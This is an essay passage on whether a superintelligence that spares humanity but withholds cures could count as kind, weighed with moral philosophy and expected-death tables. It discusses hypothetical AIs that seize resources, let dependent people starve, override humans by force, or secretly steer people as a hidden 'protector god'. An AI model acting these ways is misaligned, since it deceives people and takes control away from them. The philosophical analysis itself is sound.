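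Respect for boundaries most resembles libertarian deontology, which is based on self-ownership. D'Alessandro thinks this view might avoid the argument against having children, but he raises other familiar problems. Someone could buy up all of a resource that people need to live, a company could price a drug beyond patients' reach, and a hobbyist could engineer a deadly virus in a garage. He also imagines an AI that acquires much of what civilisation depends on by permissible means, then refuses to sell it at prices people can afford.

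D'Alessandro claims that good rules do not guarantee safety. He does not predict that an AI would behave in these ways, and he thinks research on moral AI is worthwhile. Most people would abandon a moral theory if they found that it recommended extinction, but he doubts that an AI would reliably do the same. This worry is more serious for an AI that maximises a fixed score than for one that has learned common sense from human writing. Dalrymple's shutdown timer would also help, because an AI that stops after a week has much less reason to consider who might settle the galaxy.

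### Expected deaths a year

For a rare disaster, the expected number of deaths a year is the chance that it happens in a given year multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A disaster with a 1 percent chance each year of killing a million people causes 10,000 expected deaths a year. The table uses the probabilities given in the discussion of each danger, where there are any. Most of the death tolls for rare disasters are guesses, so the table gives a range where the uncertainty is greatest.

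| Danger | Expected deaths a year | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Disease and ageing | 55 million | Deaths stay at the 2023 level |
| Nuclear war | 50,000 to 4.8 million | Chance of 0.05% to 0.24% a year; 100 million to 2 billion deaths |
| Dependence on an AI that withdraws | 40,000 to 4 million | Chance of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year; 4 billion deaths |
| Engineered pandemics | 3,000 to 3 million | Chance of 0.3% to 1.5% a year; 1 million to 200 million deaths |
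| Earthquakes, eruptions and other natural disasters | 70,000 | 50,000 in an average year, plus a 1 in 550 chance of an eruption like Tambora's that kills 10 million |
| Asteroids | 160 | Chance of 1 in 14 million a year that an undiscovered asteroid at least a kilometre wide kills 2 billion; smaller ones add about 20 |

The estimate for dependence is the weakest. No evidence supports either probability, and the risk is zero for people who have never relied on an AI. The pandemic estimate leaves out mirror bacteria, because nobody knows how likely they are. If they had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone, they would add about 80,000 expected deaths a year. The pandemic estimate also leaves out natural pandemics. One as deadly as covid-19 every hundred years would add about 220,000 deaths a year.

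The order of the middle rows could easily change, but disease would stay at the top. Even if the highest figure in every other row were correct, those dangers together would cause about 12 million expected deaths a year, less than a quarter as many as disease. The risk of human extinction would have to be about 0.7 percent a year to match disease.

People would experience disease and nuclear war differently in ways that an average doesn't show. Disease will kill about as many people tomorrow as it does today. A nuclear war would probably not happen in the next hundred years, even at the experts' rate, and a government could ignore the danger for decades without visible consequence. If the war did come, it could kill more people in two years than disease does in thirty.

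Expected deaths also leave out what happens to the survivors. People who lose relatives to cancer still have schools, farms and a government, and their children can keep looking for a cure. A large nuclear war or a mirror bacterium could destroy the institutions survivors would need to recover. Someone who gives much weight to later generations could reasonably consider a small chance of extinction worse than 55 million deaths a year.

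### What each policy would prevent

The next table shows what an AI would do about each danger under the three policies. The night-watchman column leaves out any help from AIs other than the guardian.

| Danger | Strict non-interference | Night-watchman AI | Help on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and ageing | Prevents nothing | Prevents almost nothing, unless it also guards against natural infections | Could prevent most deaths among people it can reach |
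| Asteroids | Prevents nothing | Prevents nothing, unless it treats an impact as a violation | Deflects them or gives astronomers their orbits |
| Earthquakes and eruptions | Prevents nothing | Prevents nothing, though a duty to guarantee basic resources could prevent famine | Sends warnings and helps store food |
| Nuclear war | Prevents nothing, even after a false alarm | Prevents nearly all of it, by force if necessary | Corrects false alarms and inspects weapons, but cannot stop a government that refuses |
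| Engineered pandemics | Prevents nothing | Stops attacks, and accidents if it may act on risk alone | Supplies vaccines and cleaner air, and helps police who ask |
| Dependence | Causes none if it has always stayed out; otherwise lets people starve | Helps only if it must keep promises or guarantee resources | Keeps working and trains people to take over, if they ask in time |

A night-watchman AI that prevented every nuclear war and engineered pandemic would save from 53,000 lives a year on the lowest estimates to 7.8 million on the highest. An AI that helped on request could eventually save most of the 55 million people who die of disease each year, but it would offer much less protection against a government or a person determined to kill. An AI could follow both policies, so that each covered the other's main weakness.

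Some rescues impose nothing on anyone, such as deflecting an asteroid decades before impact, publishing a drug's formula or sending a tsunami warning. Others, such as surgery, vaccination or cooling a volcano, need the consent of one patient or one country. Preventing deaths from disease rarely requires anything more intrusive. Disease accounts for more than four-fifths of all expected deaths, even using the highest estimates for every other cause, so an AI could prevent most of the deaths in the table without overriding anyone.

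The remaining rescues must override someone. A government about to launch its missiles will not agree to let an AI disable them, and a terrorist will not agree to give up a virus. A contributor to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* gives the example of killing Hitler in 1940, which would have violated his boundary but which most people would have thought right. The contributor concludes that no finite list of rules could ensure humanity's survival, because boundaries conflict at too many levels. That conclusion seems too pessimistic about the clearest cases, since a rule could allow an AI to disable a missile to save a city. It is more persuasive about disputes such as Taiwan's, where people disagree about whose boundary is at stake.

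Somebody therefore has to decide whom the AI may override. Dalrymple proposed looking for a compromise that everyone would prefer to a lottery in which one randomly chosen person decides everything. A commenter objected that this would give fanatics too much power. If a few people would use a win to have the AI torture everyone they considered a heretic, everyone else would accept very bad terms to avoid the lottery.

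## Whether an AI that lets people die can be kind

An AI under strict non-interference never has to decide whom it may override, because it overrides nobody. It also lets about 55 million people a year die of disease, most of whom it could save without overriding anyone. It may well harm no one, but that isn't enough to make it kind, though a defender might call it kind for leaving people in peace and say they should be grateful to so powerful a being.

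People could judge this AI by whether it wrongs anybody by violating their rights, whether it behaves decently, and whether it is kind. Behaving decently means doing the minimum that anyone would expect of it, even for people who have no right to its help. Kindness depends mostly on motive, since a kind person cares about others for their sake and acts on that care. An AI could be kind in this sense without feelings, as long as people's good was one of its aims and not just a means to something else.

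### Justice and charity

In *Euthanasia*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1977) distinguishes two virtues, justice and charity, that an AI could have separately. Justice covers what people owe one another, including leaving each other alone and providing certain services. Charity is "the virtue which attaches us to the good of others". A murderer acts unjustly because the victim had a right not to be killed. Someone who fails to help a person in danger normally lacks only charity, unless they had agreed to help, as a bodyguard or firefighter does.

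Foot explains rights with the example of a private parking space. Nobody else may park there, but if snow blocks it, nobody else has to clear it. The right to life mostly works the same way. Nobody may shoot or poison a person, but only a few people, such as that person's doctor, have to keep them alive.

Another philosopher, James Rachels, had argued that watching a child drown in a bath would be just as bad as pushing its head under. Foot agrees that both would be wicked. But pushing the child under is unjust, whereas leaving it to drown is "a particularly glaring example of lack of charity" and no injustice. (Philosophers dispute whether causing a death is worse in itself than allowing one, but Foot's distinction does not depend on the answer.)

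A hands-off AI is in the position of the person beside the bath. Suppose it has never harmed a woman with dementia, never promised her anything and never stopped people from looking for a cure. On Foot's account, she has no right to its help, so it does not wrong her by letting her die, but it shows her no charity. If people had come to depend on the AI, or if it had banned research that might have saved her, justice might also require it to help her.

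Foot also mentions the right of elderly parents to support from their children, which does not rest on a contract. She thinks such rights depend partly on a society's existing arrangements. No society has an arrangement under which AIs support the people who built them, which weakens the argument that a superintelligence owes its makers something similar. The companies that build AI are also more like manufacturers than parents.

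### The minimally decent Samaritan

In *A Defense of Abortion*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1971) imagines a woman who wakes up to find that strangers have connected a famous violinist to her kidneys. He will die unless he stays connected for nine months. Thomson thinks the woman would be very kind to stay, but that he has no right to make her, because a right to life does not include a right to everything one needs to live.

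Thomson then reduces the time to one hour, with no effect on the woman's health. The violinist still has no right to use her kidneys, but now it would be "indecent to refuse". In another example, only the touch of the film actor Henry Fonda's hand can save a sick person. It would be "frightfully nice" of him to fly in from the West Coast, but he ought to help if he only has to cross the room.

"A Defense of Abortion" imagines a patient who will die unless Henry Fonda touches her brow. Its author, Judith Jarvis Thomson, holds that the patient has no right to his touch even if he is in the same room, because she finds it shocking that rights should fade as they become harder to honour. She thinks Fonda would be callous but not unjust if he refused to cross the room, and she considers callousness just as grave a charge as injustice. A superintelligence that could save people by publishing a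 formula would always be in the position of Fonda in the same room, able to save a life with little effort.

Thomson calls someone who meets this basic standard a Minimally Decent Samaritan. The Good Samaritan of the Bible does more, helping a wounded stranger at some sacrifice to himself. Her example is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which 38 neighbours were said to have seen or heard without calling the police. Later investigations found that far fewer people had understood what was happening. Thomson writes that a minimally decent neighbour would have called the police, though nobody had to risk their life by confronting the murderer. An AI that sees a tsunami two hours from the coast and sends no warning does not meet this standard either.

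Her distinction between unjust and callous behaviour depends on who owns what. A boy who keeps a whole box of chocolates is unjust if it was given to him and his younger brother together, but merely stingy if it belongs to him alone. People might claim a share of any cure an AI invents, because the AI would have learned its medicine from centuries of human research. That claim has some force, though human scientists also learn from their predecessors without owing everyone a share of each discovery. Even if the claim fails and the cure belongs to the AI alone, the AI would still be stingy to withhold it.

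The table applies the three judgements to several ways an AI might behave, assuming that it has no special duty to help.

| What the AI does | Wrongs nobody? | Decent? | Kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the sunlight people need | No | No | No |
| Harms no one and ignores requests for cheap cures | Yes | No | No |
| Publishes cures to keep people from causing trouble | Yes | Yes | No, since it acts for its own benefit |
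| Publishes cures because people want to live | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forces a cure on adults who have refused it, for their own good | No | No | Its motive may be kind |

### A rescuer who risks nothing

Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argues that someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a child's life. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (1997), the rescuer also misses a class, and Singer reports that his students unanimously see an obligation to help.

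Singer derives this from the principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. His weaker version applies only if the outcome would be very bad and preventing it would require no morally significant sacrifice.

Peter Singer, writing during a refugee crisis in East Bengal, concluded that people in rich countries should give far more to famine relief. In his view, it makes no difference that the refugees are thousands of miles away or that millions of other people could also help.

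Many readers accept what Singer says about the pond but resist this conclusion because it demands so much. Saving one child ruins some clothes, but another child is always in danger, and Singer accepts that the stronger principle might require people to give until they suffered as much as those they were helping. Donors also get tired, have families to support and cannot always tell whether their money does any good.

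A superintelligence would have none of these difficulties. It could work on everyone's illnesses at once without tiring or neglecting anything else it cared about. So Singer's weaker principle is enough to require it to help, and that principle is much harder to reject. The AI also could not leave the job to others, as a donor might, because nobody else yet knows how to cure dementia.

Singer also challenges Foot's account by arguing that people draw the line between duty and charity in the wrong place. He thinks refusing to give to famine relief is wrong in the same way as leaving the child in the pond. All three philosophers would condemn the AI, but they disagree about whether it would violate the rights of the people it let die. The distinction matters between humans because courts enforce rights and seldom compel generosity, but no court could compel a superintelligence to do anything.

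The distinction would still matter to AI developers. If they trained an AI to respect everyone's rights but gave it no other concern for people, it could follow its training perfectly and still let the child in the pond drown.

Singer also considers why most societies treat helping strangers as optional. One explanation, from the philosopher J. O. Urmson, is that moral duties prohibit behaviour that would make living together impossible. A society can survive if its members ignore a famine abroad, but not if they murder and steal. People and a hands-off AI could likewise coexist indefinitely even if the AI never cured anyone. Singer replies that Urmson's explanation accounts for the custom but doesn't justify it.

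### Carlsmith on being nice

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Joe Carlsmith asks how a powerful agent should treat others who want different things. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips. People usually object that paperclips are worthless, but Carlsmith points out that an AI could kill everyone just as easily for the sake of something better. A utilitarian who wanted to maximize pleasure might also replace human bodies with something that produced it more efficiently.

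Carlsmith borrows an example that Yudkowsky put to the podcaster Lex Fridman. In the example, Fridman is trapped inside a computer that belongs to very slow aliens, whose society he would like to change. A nice person would not kill them all to escape, even if he could. Carlsmith's explanation is that a nice person gives other people's preferences "intrinsic weight", so the aliens' wish not to die is in itself a reason not to kill them.

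Giving weight to others' preferences rules out killing and enslaving them, and it includes "actively helping them (on their own terms) in cheap ways". It does not mean obeying every preference, and Carlsmith rejects a pure form of the idea, partly because some people enjoy cruelty.

Carlsmith is writing mainly about how humans should behave, including towards AIs, but his account can equally be applied to how an AI treats humans. A man who asks for a drug to stop his dementia has a very clear preference. The AI could publish the formula with almost no effort and leave him to decide whether to take the drug, so it would be helping him on his own terms. If it gave his wishes any weight, it would need a reason to refuse, and refusing without one would not be nice.

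Soares's "pseudokindness" leads to the same result. People prefer surviving cancer just as they prefer not being killed by an AI, and it would be odd for an AI that cared about their preferences to respect only the second.

Carlsmith thinks a nice agent should often leave others alone. If Fridman woke up among peaceful aliens who spent everything they had on paperclips and did not suffer, he should mostly let them continue, even if he thought it a waste. But those aliens are content and have not asked him for anything. The same restraint would look much less kind if they were dying of a disease he could cure and begging him for the formula.

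Carlsmith also doesn't think respect for boundaries is enough for a good future. He warns that agents could respect property and obey the law while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared from the world. Some agents must care about those things and have enough power to protect them.

### The cost of sunlight and the cost of help

An AI that had spared the Earth could hardly claim that it couldn't afford to help. The Earth receives about 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, the share that Yudkowsky gives in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The Sun gives off about 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, so an AI that could collect all of it would give up

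4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 3.83 × 10²⁶ ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts

to leave the Earth its share. Everything people do with fuel and electricity, from farming to steelmaking, uses a little under 2 × 10¹³ watts. The AI could therefore spend as much energy on helping people as the whole human economy uses, and this would add only about one nine-thousandth to what it had already given up. In Yudkowsky's comparison, Bernard Arnault would pay less than one cent on top of his 77 dollars.

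The comparison rests on several assumptions.

- The AI has built enough collectors to use the light it leaves for the Earth. Before then, the sunlight costs it nothing, though working around people might still delay its expansion.
- Energy is a fair measure of cost. Help also takes materials and computing time, but an AI with machines across the solar system should have plenty of both.
- As much energy as the human economy uses would be enough. This is probably generous, since health care makes up only about a tenth of the world economy and a published formula takes almost no energy at all.
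- Help does not endanger the AI. A cure for dementia would not help people build a rival superintelligence, but teaching them everything it knew about computing might.

The AI might also recover some energy by collecting the heat that the Earth radiates into space, so it could give up less by sparing the planet than the calculation implies. Even if it recovered nine-tenths of the sunlight's value this way, aid on the scale of the human economy would add only about one nine-hundredth to what it gives up.

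These figures also limit what the AI could consistently want. Let c be the cost of leaving the Earth its sunlight, V the value the AI places on people going on living as they do now, and H the value it places on helping them. Sparing people is worth the cost if V > c, and helping them is worth it if H > c / 9,000. If the AI spares people but finds help too expensive, then

V > c and H < c / 9,000, so V > 9,000 × H

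In other words, it must value sparing people more than 9,000 times as much as helping them. That would be very strange for an AI that cared how long people lived. By Bostrom's figures, people alive today would live 40 more years without rejuvenation treatments and 1,400 with them. Sparing them would therefore give them 40 years, and helping them would add 1,360, which is 34 times as much.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post points out that an AI might care about people, but too little to keep them alive. If it would pay only one dollar to keep someone alive, that person dies once their air and food cost it more than that. This is a good reason to doubt that very slight concern would save anyone. But the hands-off AI has already given up more by leaving humanity alone than it would have to give up to prevent these deaths. If it did so out of concern for people, that concern should easily be strong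 enough to make it prevent the deaths too.

### Nesov and the separation view

Vladimir Nesov reaches a similar conclusion in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He thinks that if companies soon build AI that can do research on its own, the most likely future is one where people survive and live well but never control more than a tiny part of the universe. He calls this permanent disempowerment.

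He begins with factory-farmed animals, which suffer because people want their meat and eggs as cheaply as possible. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would have no reason to put them in conditions that harmed them. It would know how to help them, but its matter and energy would be limited. Once it had set some aside for humanity, it could make life there as good as those resources allowed. Curing diseases would take knowledge the AI already had, so people with a small share of resources could still be healthy, though they could not use that share to become as powerful as the AI.

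Nesov acknowledges that his argument depends on the AI caring at least slightly about humanity. He suggests that AIs might pick up this concern from training on human writing. He thinks people would probably not want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out or suffer if they could prevent it using few resources and at no risk.

Some commenters doubt the comparison. One points to indigenous peoples and to the many species humans have driven to extinction, and asks why AIs trained on human writing would behave better. Another replies that people spend something on endangered species, and that humanity could survive on a similar share of an AI's resources. A third thinks the outcome is fragile, because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out and one that valued them slightly more would share power with them.

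In a reply to commenters, the author puts the chance of extinction at about 20 percent and the chance that humanity gets a significant part of the universe at about 2 percent. The author gives most of the remaining probability to permanent disempowerment. These are rough guesses, like Greenblatt's.

Nesov is also mainly concerned with the future of humanity as a whole, which might include few or no biological humans. The comments include a scenario in which an AI lets everyone die and later recreates humanity from genetic data and internet archives. That would preserve humanity's future in his sense, but it would not help anyone who has cancer today. His argument gives living people reason to expect cures only if the AI cares about them as individuals.

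*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a post by mkualquiera, describes an outcome closer to strict non-interference. A superintelligence (ASI) moves its work into space and pursues things people cannot understand, which the post jokingly calls "hyperwaffles". Humans go back to trading mostly with one another, and their descendants might feel as if nobody had ever built a superintelligence.

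A reader asked whether this meant that the AI would never cure any diseases. The author answered that a cure might take the AI a few microseconds of work, and that it could share the result once and leave people to produce it. The AI would also have a selfish reason to help, since desperate people might attack its machines. Occasional help during a pandemic or a climate disaster would reduce that risk with little effort.

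The answer makes a plausible case that the AI could help people without giving up much, but it gives little reason to expect that it would. People have always lived with cancer and old age without becoming desperate enough to attack anyone over them, so an AI that wanted only to keep people calm might stop a new plague but ignore dementia. In another reply, the author agrees that people would gain little from building a superintelligence and that the period before separation would be extremely dangerous. But if the AI shared even a few major cures, people would gain a great deal.

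### Reasons to spare people without caring about them

Nesov's argument and the calculation about sunlight both work well if an AI spares people because it cares about them. But it might spare them for some other reason, and then its restraint would be little evidence of whether it would also help them.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post compares humanity to an inherited art object. Storing it costs perhaps a dollar a year, and a stranger might one day pay much more for it. An AI could likewise keep people in case it met aliens who wanted them. But someone who stores an art object tries to keep it unchanged. If the aliens were interested in humans as evolution had made them, people who still aged and died might be worth more than people the AI had cured.

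An AI might also want to impress other superintelligences. If it killed the people who made it, others might conclude that it betrays those who have helped it, and refuse to deal with it. Another commenter doubts this, because humans could no more negotiate with a superintelligence than rocks could, so others might not hold their deaths against it. Even if killing people would damage its reputation, the AI would have to help them only as much as its audience expected, and leaving them alone might be enough.

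A third possibility is that the AI follows a rule against crossing boundaries. An AI built on Dalrymple's boundary score, for example, could protect people from violence but have no reason to treat their tumours.

The AI might instead regard the sunlight as people's property. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objects to the Arnault comparison because people would be asking to keep something they already have, whereas a stranger who asks Arnault for 77 dollars is asking for a gift. An honest man might leave a stranger's 77 dollars alone but refuse to give the stranger any money. In Foot's terms he would have justice without charity, and the AI might too.

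The amount of sunlight the AI gives up fits these explanations at least as well as it fits concern for people. Yudkowsky estimates that all human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, or about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that cared only about keeping people alive could do so with far less sunlight than the Earth receives. Leaving the oceans and deserts lit as well suggests that it wants to leave things as they are or respects people's wish to keep their planet.

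So we can't conclude that an AI is likely to cure people just because it has spared humanity. The inequality V > 9,000 × H would be ordinary for an AI that values its own restraint and places no value on helping, even though it looks absurd for one that values people's lives.

### What a refusal would reveal

People could learn more about the AI's motive by asking it for help. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* defines kindness as helping someone in need for that person's sake, not for payment or the helper's advantage. The help can be small if the need is great. In Aristotle's example, a man gave someone a mat in the Lyceum, a gymnasium in Athens. Kindness is greater when nobody else can help, as with diseases only a superintelligence could cure.

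Aristotle then explains how a speaker can argue that an apparent kindness wasn't one. The speaker can say that the helper acted out of self-interest, by accident or under compulsion, or point out that the helper refused the same person a smaller service. A man who lends his neighbour a house but won't lend him a ladder probably had a reason other than kindness for lending the house.

A hands-off AI has left people the Earth's sunlight but refuses them a cure that would take far less of its resources. By Aristotle's test, this is evidence that it did not leave them the sunlight for their sake. If it gave no thought to people and left them the sunlight because taking it would break a rule, then leaving it was not a kindness.

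The evidence is not conclusive, because a small service can carry a large risk, and Aristotle was advising speakers on how to win an argument. Its strength depends on how often an AI that did care about people would refuse. Suppose that half of the AIs that might spare humanity would do so out of concern and half for other reasons. Suppose also that 10 percent of the concerned ones and 90 percent of the others would refuse to publish a cure. After a refusal, the chance that the AI cares about people is

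(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

If half of the concerned AIs would refuse, perhaps because they feared doing harm or thought people should solve their own problems, the chance rises to about 36 percent. These numbers are all invented, but they show that anyone defending the AI's kindness needs to explain why a kind AI would refuse.

The AI's refusals would also help us judge whether it was kind. An AI that withheld dangerous biological knowledge but sent tsunami warnings might well care about people. Withholding the warnings too would be harder to defend, because a warning that people can check and ignore carries very little risk.

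The AI's motive also affects how long people could count on being left alone. If it were keeping them for a possible buyer, it might stop once it was sure no buyer existed, though searching the universe could take millions of years. An AI that valued restraint for its own sake could be much more reliable and might never harm anyone, but it might also never answer a request for a cure.

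## Reasons a kind AI might hold back

A kind AI might refuse to help people if it expected the help to harm them. It might fear that they would misuse what it gave them, or come to depend on the AI and stop solving their own problems. It might also doubt its own judgement of what was good for them. Few people call parents, doctors or aid workers unkind when they hold back for these reasons.

These can all be good reasons to withhold some kinds of help. But to justify strict non-interference, a reason has to apply to every kind of help, including a drug for someone who is dying and has asked for it.

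### Soares and Christiano on helping weaker creatures

In 2023 Soares and Christiano argued about how a powerful AI would treat weaker creatures, in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano thought an AI might well care a little about what such creatures want, because people do. He wrote that people care slightly about actual cows getting what cows want, and not just about having cows around. Soares agreed that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he expected most ways of satisfying preferences to go badly.

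Soares feared that people would get power before they had the wisdom to use it. If an AI simply granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would survive their own. He mentioned teenagers, many of whom have foolish philosophies and might commit themselves to one forever if they could. A series of smaller wishes could also do damage. Suppose a grieving man asks an AI to dull his grief, then to remove his anxiety, then his boredom, and so on for years. He may welcome every change and still become someone who would have horrified his earlier self.

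Soares also feared that helpers would reshape the creatures they helped. He guessed that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it "the meaning of friendship" rather than grant its wishes or leave it to mature. He felt the same temptation. He might pay five dollars to give all fish what they wanted, but not if he could use the same money to lead them to learn about friendship instead.

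Christiano replied that ordinary kindness involves asking. If creatures hated the help they were offered, a kind person would try something else. He allowed that some utilitarians might help people in ways most people considered as bad as murder, but he thought nearly everyone else would ask the people affected first. People also respect one another by leaving each other free to decide, which doesn't require calculating what someone would want after perfect reflection.

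This deals well with help that people dislike, but less well with the case of the grieving man, who agreed to every step. Soares pressed that point. An AI could reduce the danger by telling the man where such requests tend to lead, or by making him wait before any permanent change, as doctors do before some irreversible operations. Neither precaution is perfect, and Soares ended the discussion somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep people alive but warp them.

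His fear applies mainly to help that gives people new powers, such as the power to edit their own minds. A cancer drug gives a patient back the kind of health that billions of people already have, so she can do no more damage with it than they can. A treatment for ageing is a harder case because nobody knows how a society of 500-year-olds would work, or how anyone would get rid of a dictator who never grew old. Even so, people could adopt the treatment gradually, argue about its effects and change their laws, and anyone who disliked it could stop taking it.

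### Doing nothing when unsure

One commenter on the exchange asked whether the worst outcome wasn't "just leaving the aliens alone", since someone afraid of ruining them could withhold both power and wisdom. Another called strict non-interference the "zeroth approximation" of pseudokindness, a starting point that a helper could improve on by working out which outside influences would not corrupt a creature. Researchers who study boundaries hope to answer the same question.

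Doing nothing is a safe fallback if the beings left alone are healthy and long-lived. But about 164,000 people die every day, so an AI that leaves humanity alone while it decides what to do is choosing to let many people die. It could stop a treatment that was going badly, but it could not bring back someone who died waiting for one.

An unsure AI could also offer a little help and see what happened. Suppose it had designed a cancer drug but was unsure how the drug would affect people. It could offer the drug to a thousand volunteers with four weeks to live. If the drug killed them all immediately, they would lose about 77 years of life in total. If the drug worked against every cancer, about 28,000 people would die for each day it was delayed in reaching patients.

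The AI might be confident that the drug was safe but unsure whether living longer was good for people. Christiano's suggestion is enough in this case, because the AI could ask the patients.

### Mill on help and compulsion

People may want to run their own affairs even if someone else would run them better. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of that wish. Mill held that nobody may force an adult to live differently for that adult's own good. He argued that each person knows their own circumstances far better than an outsider can, and that when the public interferes in how someone lives, it usually interferes wrongly and in the wrong place.

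Mill rejected the reading of his doctrine that an AI might cite to defend strict non-interference. He called it a great misunderstanding to take the doctrine for "selfish indifference", and wanted people to do much more for one another. He thought they may press advice even on someone who does not want it, provided that person makes the final decision. He also listed "selfish abstinence from defending them against injury" among the ways of treating others that deserve moral condemnation. An AI that followed Mill would tell a smoker plainly what his lungs looked like and offer him treatment, but would never force him to stop.

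The last chapter of *On Liberty* contains a better argument for restraint. Mill gives three reasons why a government should often not provide help, even when that help would restrict nobody's freedom.

- People usually manage their own business better than officials would.
- Even when officials would do better, people learn by doing the work themselves. Mill's examples include juries, local government and charities.
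- Every new task adds to the government's power, and this is more dangerous the more efficient the government is.

The first reason fails for a superintelligence, but the other two become more serious. Mill warned that a state that "dwarfs its men" will find that it can accomplish nothing great with small ones. A superintelligence could do so much for people that they would have nothing left to practise on.

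Mill recommended spreading power as widely as efficiency allows, while a central body gathers information and sends it out to everyone. An AI that published a cure would follow this advice very closely, because people would do everything except make the discovery, whereas an AI that ran the hospitals would follow it less closely.

### Problems worth leaving to people

A published cure would still take something away from the scientists who had hoped to find it. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* makes this complaint about superhuman AI in general, saying it "just isn't the same" if other minds make all the discoveries and inventions on people's behalf. Nesov has a similar concern in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He expects an AI that decided to look after humanity to do it as well as its allotted resources permit, which would include leaving enough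 problems unsolved that people still had meaningful challenges.

Nesov mentions this as one thing a competent helper would consider, and it leaves the helper free to choose which problems to solve. An AI could publish a cure for dementia and keep quiet about unsolved problems in mathematics. People still enjoy chess decades after computers surpassed them, and they could go on exploring caves, raising children and arguing about politics. UNESCO counted about nine million researchers across all fields in 2018, and disease kills about six times that many people every year. Most researchers who study a fatal disease would also care more about seeing it cured than about finding the cure themselves.

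It is less clear whether such help reduces people's control over their lives. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that a person can keep control of an action even if an AI foresees it or carries it out, just as people make real decisions in a world that obeys the laws of physics. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, however, argues that even an AI that doesn't seek power can, by helping people choose, narrow the options they consider until nearly everyone picks the same one. This is a real danger with an AI that advises people all day about careers, marriages and votes. A drug formula has little effect of that kind, and patients who survive because of it can go on making choices.

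### A helper that hides

An AI might try to help people while protecting their pride. One of Tegmark's imagined futures has a "protector god", which Conn describes as an essentially all-knowing and all-powerful AI that maximizes human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. Such an AI might cure dementia by making sure that the right biochemist came across the right paper, leaving her to believe she had found the cure herself.

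Curing diseases secretly would be much better for patients than strict non-interference, but the need to hide would limit how fast the AI could work. If every disease disappeared in a year, people would realise that something had intervened. If the AI spread the cures over 20 years to avoid suspicion, about 550 million people would die of disease in that time, even if annual deaths fell steadily to zero.

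The protector god also preserves only the feeling of control. The biochemist would only think she was directing her own research. People could not object to help they did not know about, so Christiano's safeguard of asking first would be useless. An AI that openly published its work would save more people and deceive none of them, though it might hurt more feelings. If people preferred to make the discoveries themselves, they could say so, and the AI could give each laboratory hints or full answers, whichever it wanted.

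### Hick on suffering and character

Some religious thinkers have had to explain why a loving and all-powerful God does not prevent suffering, and a similar question arises about a kind superintelligence. Hick (1963), in *The Problem of Evil*, suggests that God made the world for "soul-making", a process in which free people develop by struggling with real difficulties. He asks the reader to picture a world without pain, where a murderer's knife would turn to paper and a falling climber would float to the ground. Nobody would need to work or look after anyone else. Courage would have no point, people could not even form the idea of kindness, and there would be no science because the laws of nature would keep changing to protect people.

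A kind AI could remove particular dangers without creating Hick's paradise, which has none at all, though it might conclude that it should leave people their dangers. Hick accepts that a world without our trials could serve the same purpose if it had others. People cured of cancer would still fail exams, lose elections, fall in love with the wrong person and break their legs. The AI also wouldn't have to bend the laws of nature, since its drugs would work by ordinary chemistry that students could learn.

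Children who die very young are a more serious problem. A baby who dies at two days old has had no chance to become brave or generous. Her parents might become more compassionate, but then the AI would be letting one person die to improve the character of two others. They might equally become bitter. Hick admits that hardship sometimes leads to resentment, fear and "disintegration of character", and that soul-making would have very limited success if it ended at death.

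Hick therefore relies on an afterlife. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, he says that nobody can hope to state a Christian theodicy, or defence of God's goodness, without taking life after death seriously. An AI could not promise the baby an afterlife. *God and the problem of evil* concludes that, even if we grant Hick's assumptions about souls, his account cannot justify the type or amount of evil in the world.

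Hick also wanted only to show that suffering does not rule out belief in a loving God. He was not advising anyone to let others suffer. If people used his reasoning as a rule of conduct, a surgeon would have to leave a burst appendix untreated for the good of the patient's soul.

### A humble superintelligence

A superintelligence might hold back because it could be wrong about what is good. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks developers should try to build an AI that takes this possibility seriously. His *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) compares such an AI to a professor who knows far more about Kant than her students but accepts that one of them might correctly disagree with her. To stay humble, the AI could imagine another superintelligence that disagreed with it.

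Schwitzgebel also wants the AI to be cautious and "multilateral". A cautious AI tries a small step, sees how people react, and reconsiders. A multilateral one seeks approval before it acts, from people and perhaps from other AIs with different aims. His reason, which is close to the unilateralist's curse, is that a single dissenter can impose an outcome that 99 percent of people think is worse. He adds that when several superintelligences react to one another, even they often can't foresee the results of intervening.

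A humble AI would do much less than one that was sure of itself, but it would also behave very differently from one under strict non-interference. It may offer information and arguments without manipulating anyone, and it may act once it has support. If a patient asks for a drug, her doctor agrees and a regulator approves, the AI has that support. To refuse anyway, it would have to trust its own judgement over theirs.

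Schwitzgebel describes one AI that would leave people to die. It is inspired by the ancient Daoists, who on his reading valued the patterns of the world, including death, for their own sake. A Daoist superintelligence might regard people as a nature lover regards wild animals, and let nature take its "sometimes painful course". Unlike wild animals, though, people can say that they would prefer antibiotics. A reader, Jared Harris, objected that this attitude could turn into preserving natural beauty against the wishes of the people who were part of it, or into managing them invisibly, as the protector god does. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

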